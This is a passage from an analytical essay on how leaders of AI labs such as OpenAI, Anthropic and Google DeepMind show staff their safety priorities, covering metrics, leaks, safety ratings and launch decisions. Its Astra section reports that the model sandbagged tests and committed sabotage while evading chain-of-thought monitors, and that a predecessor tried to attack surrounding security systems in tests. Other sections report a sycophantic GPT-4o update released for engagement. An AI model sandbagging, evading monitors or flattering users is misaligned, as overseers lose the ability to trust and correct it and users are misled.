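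Finally, employees have to know about the decision. If a chief executive quietly turns down a profitable contract because of its risks, the staff learn nothing from it, even if a historian later finds the letter and learns something about the executive. Employees also need some idea of the reason. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues were "left guessing where the line is". OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Everyone at the company knew about the dismissals, but two employees could have drawn opposite lessons from them.

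### A worked example

Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that the leaders put safety first, meaning they would accept a serious commercial loss to avoid a serious risk. When something happens, the employee compares how likely it would have been if the leaders put safety first with how likely it would have been if they didn't. The numbers here are invented.

| What the employee sees | Probability if leaders put safety first | Probability if they don't | Belief afterwards that they do |
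|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that safety comes first | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| A costly launch delay that the leaders chose | 0.40 | 0.05 | 89% |
| A delay that the government ordered | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| A launch on schedule | 0.60 | 0.95 | 39% |

If the employee starts at even odds, the new belief is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. For the costly delay, that is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. The delay is eight times as likely under one kind of leader as under the other, while the statement is only about 1.06 times as likely. It would take nearly forty independent statements to shift the employee's belief as much as one delay, and statements written by the same communications team are unlikely to be independent.

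A launch on schedule is fairly weak evidence, because even very careful leaders often have no reason to delay. But five in a row would lower an outsider's belief that the leaders are careful from 50% to about 9%, if each launch was a separate opportunity to delay. This fits Schein's view that leaders teach more through consistency than through intensity.

The result for the costly delay depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that leaders who don't put safety first would delay anyway. Companies also postpone products because of bugs, a shortage of chips or a rival's announcement. If such leaders would delay 30% of the time for these reasons, the same delay moves the belief only to 57%. So people who disagree about what a delay meant should mostly argue about what else could have caused it. Outsiders may have only a press release to go on, while employees can often find out by asking a colleague.

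### Who talks to journalists

Unhappy employees have more reason to contact a reporter than contented ones. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports that more than two dozen sources at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that their companies' unreleased models were unsafe to release. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) adds that some of them thought executives were out of touch with the size of the risks. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model from the public while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe".

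The two companies employ thousands of people. If they had 5,000 between them and 1% were worried enough to talk, a reporter could find fifty sources. The article is therefore good evidence that some insiders hold this view, but not of how many do. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described similar fears two and a half years earlier, but the two articles don't show whether those fears had become more common. A specific claim, such as that a team skipped a particular test on a particular date, is more useful because someone can check it, however unhappy the source was.

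Some critics are current employees. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", senior colleagues who were staying publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A count like this is better evidence than anonymous sources, because readers can compare it with the size of the company. It is also ambiguous, because people who criticize their employer openly and keep their jobs may work somewhere that tolerates disagreement, which would reflect well on the lab.

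Fear biases the evidence in the other direction. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported on a study in which 82% of AI workers stayed quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. The figure may not apply to leading labs, since "AI workers" may include many people who have never worked at one. But if lab employees behave even somewhat similarly, leaks could exaggerate the discontent at one lab and understate it at another, and leaders may know less about their staff's opinions than they think.

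### What companies choose to disclose

Most public information about a lab comes from the lab. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies can also leave things out. The Institute's 2026 survey asked each company roughly how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI named the leaders of its safety teams and listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but none of them gave a number. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only company that did, answering "10+".

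Z.ai's answer of ten people now makes it look worse than if it had left the question blank, because readers can only criticize a number they have. Outside estimates of undisclosed headcounts are rough. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

The same thing happens with disputes. The Index's record of how companies treat employees who raise concerns has a long entry for Google DeepMind, though some of it concerns other parts of Google, including a sales employee in Britain whose claims a tribunal dismissed. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French developer Mistral, the Institute found no reported whistleblowers, retaliation or leaks. These companies may treat critics well, but it may also be that their employees are afraid to talk or that few journalists cover them closely. Some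 of the Index's reviewers found little to evaluate, while others counted the lack of reported incidents in the companies' favor.

Observers also shouldn't treat silence as guilt. The Institute warned in its 2025 report that it graded companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. If silence is equally likely at a good lab and a bad one, it shouldn't change an observer's belief about the lab, just as the government-ordered delay shouldn't. A blank entry for DeepSeek should make an observer less sure about the company.

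### Choosing cases after the fact

When something goes wrong at a lab, reporters look for warnings that its leaders ignored, and they usually find some. Another lab may have ignored similar warnings without an accident, and nobody writes about it. Anyone who collects only the famous cases will conclude that ignored warnings lead to disaster, without knowing how often they lead to nothing. Admirers of a lab can make a similar mistake by judging it on the one launch it postponed.

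A fairer method is to choose a type of decision first and then look at every example, such as all of a lab's major launches over two years, including the dull ones. It also helps to set the criteria before the events happen. The Future of Life Institute partly does this, since 35 of the 37 indicators in its 2026 Index come from the previous edition. The two new ones cover safety incidents and military use, which had both been in the news.

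### What the outside ratings measure

In the Summer 2026 Index, the latest edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence from before June 3, 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Only five of the companies answered the Institute's survey.

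These grades mainly cover published practices, such as dangerous-capability tests, safety frameworks and disclosure. The Institute admits that its approach may undervalue safety culture. Only one indicator deals mainly with culture, and it is one of four under governance and accountability. If reviewers gave the four indicators equal weight, it would count for about 4% of the overall grade, but each reviewer could choose their own weights.

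That one indicator is close to Schein's approach. It covers how a company has treated past whistleblowers, what its leaders do to encourage or discourage dissent, which agreements departing staff have to sign, and who has left over safety concerns. It gives recent evidence twice the weight of older cases, so that a company can benefit from reforming. But it also treats a low number of leaks as a good sign, on the theory that the company is dealing with problems internally, even though frightened employees don't leak much either.

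The Index's reviewers often found that companies' conduct did not match their written policies. They judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated whistleblowers in ways that were inconsistent with their policies, and that leaders' reassuring public messages at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match how those companies did business and lobbied. Schein would have expected employees to learn more from the conduct than from the policies or messages. The Index can't show whether they did, because its reviewers did not interview employees.

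Some ratings rely even more on documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for having a "strong risk culture" because its safety framework mentions building risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers. This score rates an espoused value, so a company could raise its score by adding a paragraph to its framework.

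The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture at nuclear sites by visiting them and reviewing documents and procedures, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors of AI companies should judge both whether the company has safety policies and whether people actively look for hidden faults before these cause an accident. An auditor might ask to see the last ten problems that employees reported and what happened to each. Even a company that passed could not treat its culture as a finished safeguard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that safety culture grows out of how people in an organization deal with each other, so managers can't install it like a component and expect a predictable reduction in risk.

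### Asking the staff

The Index sets a standard that would be easy to check: at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of a company's staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". Its entries for the nine companies record no such survey. Labs may well run them privately. If so, publishing the results would be informative, especially if a lab promised to publish them before it knew what they were.

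Outsiders have tried asking employees directly. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders who want to report risks, opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through channels where it can get some idea of who people are, and asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. These checks can show that a respondent works at a lab, but they don't make the sample representative, because employees with a grievance are more likely to fill in a whistleblowing group's survey. AIWI does not appear to have published the survey's results yet.

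Interviews have the same weakness, though they can reveal what a policy document doesn't show. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites interviews in which many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's arrangements for reporting concerns. Employees who didn't know about a reporting channel can't have learned anything about their leaders' values from it. The campaign also notes that no major AI company published figures on how well its system worked.

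A lab could also buy a standard questionnaire. Schmidt and Slaughter (2017), in *A Strategic Leader's Guide to Transforming Culture in Large Organizations*, recommended that the US military use twelve statements from the polling company Gallup, including "At work, my opinions seem to count" and "I have a best friend at work". They warned that leaders who write their own survey tend to measure what the boss wants to measure. A standard survey would also allow comparisons between labs. But none of the twelve statements mentions safety, so a lab could score very well if its employees were happy to be winning a reckless race.

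Schein was wary of quick tests of this kind. In an interview for Human Synergistics' *A Preview of Organizational Culture and Leadership from Edgar Schein*, he attributed the demand for them to a managerial culture that likes measurement and speed, particularly in Silicon Valley. His objection is weaker for a narrow question. Employees can say whether they feel able to report a safety problem, though this is only a small part of a lab's culture. Asking them every six months would show whether a dismissal or a delayed launch had changed their answer.

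## What do AI lab leaders measure and watch?

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to count ChatGPT's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly users. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said this was controversial (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Until then, researchers had cared mainly about whether their demonstrations impressed people, and some asked why usage mattered.

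By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted on his blog, describes internal dashboards that showed ChatGPT's number of daily users. Managers also praised one model's contribution to that number in company-wide meetings and on Slack.

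Staff come to put a number first mostly through routine, without anyone having to tell them to. If executives review it every week, the meeting tends to start with whatever moved it. If it fell, the manager responsible has to explain why, so she prepares an answer and asks her own staff the same question beforehand. A team that raised the number counts as having had a good week, even if it neglected something nobody asked about.

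Employees learn more about what leaders care about from the figures leaders ask about than from what the company measures, since a large company records thousands of figures that no executive ever reads. Employees also notice what leaders ignore, as Schein saw with Ken Olsen's silence about costs at Digital Equipment.

### When the figures and the experts disagreed

In April 2025, OpenAI's engineers were preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. They built many versions, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, and ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. OpenAI says that in these trials it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and patterns of use. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

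HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and flattered people. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days when users complained about the flattery.

The people who wanted to launch HH had a chart to support their case, while Model Behavior had only its opinion. The decision to launch could still have been reasonable, because a team whose job is to judge tone may object to many versions, and an outsider would need to know how often its earlier objections had been right. But OpenAI had no figure that could have supported the team. The Decoder notes that the company ran no targeted test for excessive friendliness, and that its usual evaluations showed no problem.

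OpenAI's investigators were also not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, though they did search for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company had one warning, from a study in which its safety staff and MIT researchers followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more.

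The safety researchers thought of reminding people to take a break during very long ChatGPT sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. Nothing came of the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The objections may have been sincere, but the reminders would probably have lowered a figure that the product team wanted to raise, and the researchers would have known that without being told.

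### Code orange and code red

OpenAI uses yellow, orange and red to show staff how urgently it needs to improve a product, according to Quartz. In spring 2025 it declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's flattery and put more resources into the problem. In October, Turley declared another, telling all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

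Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" on December 1, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he told employees it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that the company would delay other projects, including advertising. He also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* mentions daily calls and temporary transfers between teams. Daily calls about a product clearly show employees that it matters to their leaders.

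In his memo, Altman made it the company's top priority to improve its models through "better use of user signals". As an example, he wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". LM Arena is a public website where visitors put the same question to two models and choose the answer they prefer. User signals are similar data from ChatGPT, which showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they liked.

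LM Arena scores and daily user counts both measure popularity, which is only loosely related to ability. Early versions of GPT-4o that engineers had trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. One person who worked on the model called the increase in daily users a "wow" bump. Training on user signals had also helped make GPT-4o so flattering, and some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make a model unsafe.

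OpenAI disputes that it was trading safety for growth. A spokeswoman told Schechner and colleagues that it balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing. Another told the Times that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and watches return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is plausible, but people also go back to things that flatter them, so return rates alone can't establish usefulness.

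The code red is strong evidence that Altman wanted ChatGPT to win users back, because he gave up advertising income and other projects for it and everyone at the company knew. It is weaker evidence that he put growth above safety. The reports don't list safety work among the delayed projects, and OpenAI said in October that it had cut the rate of answers violating its mental health guidelines by 65%. Still, an employee comparing the alarms of 2025 would have noticed that the only code red was about a rival, while the alarm about harm was a code orange.

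OpenAI's leaders also had a financial reason to watch growth, so their attention to it is weak evidence of their values. The company had committed to spend more than $1.4 trillion on computing infrastructure and needed revenue from customers to pay for it. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026), ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and the company then missed several monthly sales targets. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, worried that slow sales might leave it unable to afford the computing power it would need. OpenAI called the original Wall Street Journal report "prime clickbait" and said the company was "firing on all cylinders", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. Because safety research also depends on the company staying solvent, even an executive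 who cared mostly about safety might check the sales figures first.

### Users and rankings at the other labs

Google declared its own code red in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and it sets similar goals. In December 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that bringing the Gemini app to more consumers would be "our biggest focus next year", according to Fortune (2024). Android Authority reported a goal of 500 million monthly users. Gemini had 650 million by October 2025 and passed one billion in August 2026, according to Gulf News.

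Pichai and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, each wrote to employees that August about a change of leadership at Google DeepMind. Google published both messages under the title *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Both cite the app's 950 million monthly users. Pichai adds that Google's open models have been downloaded 900 million times and says that the lab must "continue to move fast and with clear purpose". Hassabis writes that it is critical to get the next steps right for humanity, but neither gives a safety figure. This is weak evidence of what they watch, because they were announcing a reorganization to the public as well as to staff, and people usually fill such messages with good news. A year of agendas from Google DeepMind's management meetings would be far better evidence.

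Test scores matter commercially because a high rank helps a lab win customers and sometimes recruits. But once a score becomes a goal, employees can improve it without improving the model. In 2025 Meta denied reports that its published Llama 4 results came from an internal version different from the one it released. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

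Forlini writes mainly about the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within about three hours of publishing the announcement, OpenAI changed Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, from 4.2% to 2%. It also lowered a math score for Anthropic's rival model, Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78%. By the next day, OpenAI had restored Astra's 4.2%, raised Fable's score to 83%, and changed Astra's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%.

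OpenAI said it was correcting the figures so that users could compare models fairly. Some of the changes favored Anthropic, and an engineer at another company, Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the test setup changes too. The episode therefore doesn't prove bad faith, but it shows how closely people at OpenAI watch these scores, since someone changed one by only a fifth of a percentage point.

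None of these reports describes internal targets at Anthropic or xAI, so they aren't evidence that leaders there pay less attention to growth. Anthropic had moved slightly ahead of OpenAI among corporate customers by late 2025 and has since overtaken it in revenue. With that kind of business, its leaders would more naturally watch sales and coding scores than daily chatbot visits.

### Which safety figures reach the top?

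After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the team under Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so that comes to 560,000 people, though the percentage would look tiny on a dashboard beside a goal of 5% more daily users. Whether such an estimate becomes a priority depends on executives continuing to ask for it.

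Safety scores also tend to be updated less often than commercial ones. In May 2025, OpenAI opened a public web page with its models' results on tests for harmful content, hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It planned to update the page with major model releases (Wiggers, 2025, *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*). A figure on this schedule might change a few times a year, while the daily user count changes every day. Staff may see safety figures more often than the public does. But if they don't, Schein's emphasis on consistency suggests that growth will impress them more, even if executives care more about safety.

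The thresholds in a lab's safety framework get attention mainly when staff test a new model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with tighter security and stronger protections against misuse because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology and chemistry and released it with added safeguards.

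Both companies acted without proof that their models had crossed the threshold, as one would hope. Their employees could also have concluded that a threshold adds work before a launch but doesn't prevent it.

### Is safety simply harder to count?

It may be unfair to infer leaders' priorities from their dashboards, because revenue is easy to measure, while many of the harms that safety staff worry about are rare or have never happened. A board might look at sales for five minutes every week and spend a whole day each quarter questioning the safety team. Counting its charts would wrongly suggest that it cared mostly about sales.

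This objection is partly right, so outsiders should not treat the lack of a safety metric as a lack of concern. But how easy something is to count depends partly on what leaders have paid to count. OpenAI had no detailed figures on ChatGPT's audience until it hired a company to collect them, despite its own researchers' doubts. Flattery could also be measured. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, three years before OpenAI released HH. OpenAI was working on its own test in April 2025 but had not finished it.

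The objection also assumes that leaders who lack a number will listen to expert judgment instead. With HH, OpenAI had that judgment, but the decision-makers went with the numbers. This is only one case, and the company says it has learned from it. According to The Decoder, problems such as hallucination or excessive agreeableness are now enough to stop an update. If OpenAI keeps to this, a safety team won't need better numbers than the product team's to stop one. The rule will be tested most when a version does very well with users but a few specialists dislike it for reasons they can't quantify.

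More safety metrics would not necessarily help, because employees under pressure to improve a safety score can learn to pass the test, just as they can with a coding score. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on Astra contained "barely any details" about its hallucination test and didn't give the number of questions. Executives could track a figure like that for years without learning whether the model had become more truthful.

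### Perplexity as a common gauge

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down together. He left open how anyone would measure their speed, as KIberblick points out in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a number the company's researchers had previously kept to themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that all developers should compare their models' perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

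Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next one 1/8, the product is 1/16. Guessing among four equally likely tokens each time would give the same product, so the model's perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, measured on a collection of its own source code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI used natural logarithms.

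The measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in OpenAI's figures, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of that progress came from later stages of training. Labs also split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.

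A limit on perplexity would slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that publicly downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall. The plausible range is 35% to 75%, and the figure may differ for the leading labs' private models.

Even so, publishing the figures was more informative than another statement about safety would have been. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but said the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said he hoped the field would agree on common limits. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic, Google and the other labs to publish their own scores. Anthropic has said it prefers to test what models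 can do, but Mowshowitz complains that it has not named a specific measure to use instead.

Inside a lab, a fall in perplexity has always been good news because it means the researchers training the models have succeeded. Under a shared limit, those researchers would have to report a low enough score as a reason to stop. They would learn how serious their leaders were about the limit the first time a promising model came close to it.

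## What do decisions to launch or hold back a model tell staff?

Every few months, a lab's leaders decide whether a new model is ready for customers, and employees can learn a lot from how they decide. Financial pressure to launch often conflicts with caution. Everyone can see whether the launch date moved, and because many people work on the tests, employees hear who asked for more time and whether they got it.

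Launch decisions also recur, so staff can compare each one with the last. They learn the most from decisions where somebody wanted to wait, or where the leaders accepted a loss in order to wait.

### From the first test to the release

Labs organize launches differently, but most go through four steps.

1. Testing. Staff measure what the model can do, particularly in areas such as hacking and biology. Red teamers, who play the part of attackers, try to get past its safeguards. Leaders can shorten this step simply by fixing a launch date before it begins, or extend it by letting the date depend on the results.
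2. Review. Specialists compare the results with the lab's safety framework. In 2024, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the remaining risk "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). Results are often ambiguous, so a lot depends on whether leaders want proof that a model is dangerous or proof that it isn't.
3. Sign-off. An executive or a committee accepts the specialists' advice or overrules it, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o that its Model Behavior team disliked. They can also send the model back for more work.
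4. Release. Leaders choose who gets the model first and which abilities stay locked. They can hold back only the riskiest part and sell the rest, and they can withdraw a model later.

Shortening the tests leaves less evidence than overruling the testers. When an executive overrules a tester, the tester knows it and can tell her colleagues. But a tester who has five days instead of five weeks may raise no objection in her report, because she didn't have time to find the problem.

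### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, its first big chance to use the safety framework it had published five months earlier. According to the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* adds that members of the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date the leaders had already set. OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source told the Washington Post.

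OpenAI partly agreed. A representative of the team responsible for the framework said this was "just not the best way to do it" and that the company was rethinking its approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. A spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

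The single week applied to the new tests for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI tested the model for much longer in other ways. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers worked on it from early March to late June, finishing more than a month after the launch.

The rush has a fairly innocent explanation. Staff expected GPT-4o to pass, so leaders may have reasonably thought that it posed little danger, and a team using a procedure for the first time often takes longer than planned. The party invitations are harder to excuse, because they showed employees that their leaders did not expect any test result to change the date. Employees can easily mistake a test that can't change anything for a formality. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat".

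A year later, testers had similar complaints. Some had only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to a Financial Times report summarized in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called this "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3 and says people involved described less thorough tests, too few resources and a wish to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

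OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations quicker. That is plausible, since a lab can reuse tests it built for earlier models, and OpenAI had few of those when it tested GPT-4. But if both accounts are right, anyone who tested GPT-4o and then o3 would have seen the same thing happen twice, despite the promise to rethink.

### Anthropic keeps Mythos from the public

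In April 2026, Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to put it on general sale. The company thought Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to a consortium called Project Glasswing, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports. The members, which included Apple, Google and Microsoft, were to use it to repair existing software. Anthropic had never published a model card for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But it had held back an early version of Claude in 2022.

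Sam Altman dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". Days later, OpenAI began offering its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to vetted security teams, according to Machine Herald (2026). That weakens his criticism without refuting it, because a company can worry about a model and also enjoy the publicity. Calling a model too dangerous to sell suggests it is very powerful, which can impress investors. In June, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, after a funding round valued it at $965 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Several Glasswing members were also large potential customers, so the restricted release may have cost Anthropic less than it seems.

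Marketing explains Anthropic's next steps less well. On June 9, it released Fable 5, the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but with much stronger safeguards. In the month before, it had moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also took two measures that customers dislike. It set its classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, to refuse many harmless ones, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

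The transfers were probably the clearest signal to employees. Most would never read a 244-page model card, but they would notice if the engineer at the next desk dropped a project to work on safeguards. They might still disagree about whether this meant that safety came before other work or that the company was doing whatever it took to get its best model on sale. The transfers evidently didn't reassure everyone, since people at Anthropic were among the insiders who later told Axios that unreleased models were unsafe to release.

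### When the government decides

On the afternoon of Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tried, including some of its own much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

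The withdrawal was forced, so it isn't evidence of caution, but Anthropic's leaders could choose what to say about it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair legal process.

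Employees could have taken this in different ways. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, speculated that some safety-minded people at Anthropic might welcome the order because it would slow AI development. If so, those employees would have heard their leaders treat a halt to new models as an obviously bad outcome. Others would have seen the company defend a carefully tested product against an order based on little evidence.

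Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary coding work more often. Anthropic built it while trying to get its models back, so leaders who cared only about sales would probably have done the same, even though the decision looks like another sacrifice for safety when viewed alone.

Kahn describes two theories about the government's motives. Some observers thought it was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Others thought Anthropic had talked about its models as if they were weapons until officials believed they were. Either theory would give leaders at other labs a reason to be less open about what their models can do.

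Two weeks after the order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies got access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

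OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). Legally it may have been, but its leaders had just watched a competitor lose its two best models overnight. Altman told staff in a question-and-answer session that the government had asked for the restriction, and that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to an insider, possibly an attendee, who spoke to The Information. Employees therefore learned that Altman would openly give them a commercial reason for a decision that looked cautious from outside.

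### Four weeks for Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

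Further tests confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one in which Astra attacked 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. It released the model 27 days after the first announcement, on September 3.

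The company also accepted other drawbacks. At first, it let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It warned other customers that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. It also ran monitors on every task in which Astra used tools, which took a significant amount of compute.

OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness. One way to catch a misbehaving model is to read its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this was harder with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. The leaders were willing to delay the release a few weeks for better safeguards, but not to hold it back until researchers had solved this problem.

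They had a reasonable case for launching Astra. In tests that tempted each model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to 56% of the time and Astra never did. If Astra behaves better than the model customers already have, keeping the old one in service also carries a risk. But this argument partly depends on telling when a model is behaving well only because it suspects a test, which gets harder as the model's chain of thought becomes less reliable.

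The delay wasn't entirely a free choice. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own framework called for stronger safeguards. After June, OpenAI's leaders also had good reason to fear that the government would step in if they released a dangerous model carelessly. A two-week pause in some training after a security incident had already held up part of the work.

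Still, the leaders had written the framework themselves and had room to interpret it. They could have waited for proof that Astra was critical before slowing down. The framework also left them to decide when the safeguards were good enough, even though their company wanted to sell the model.

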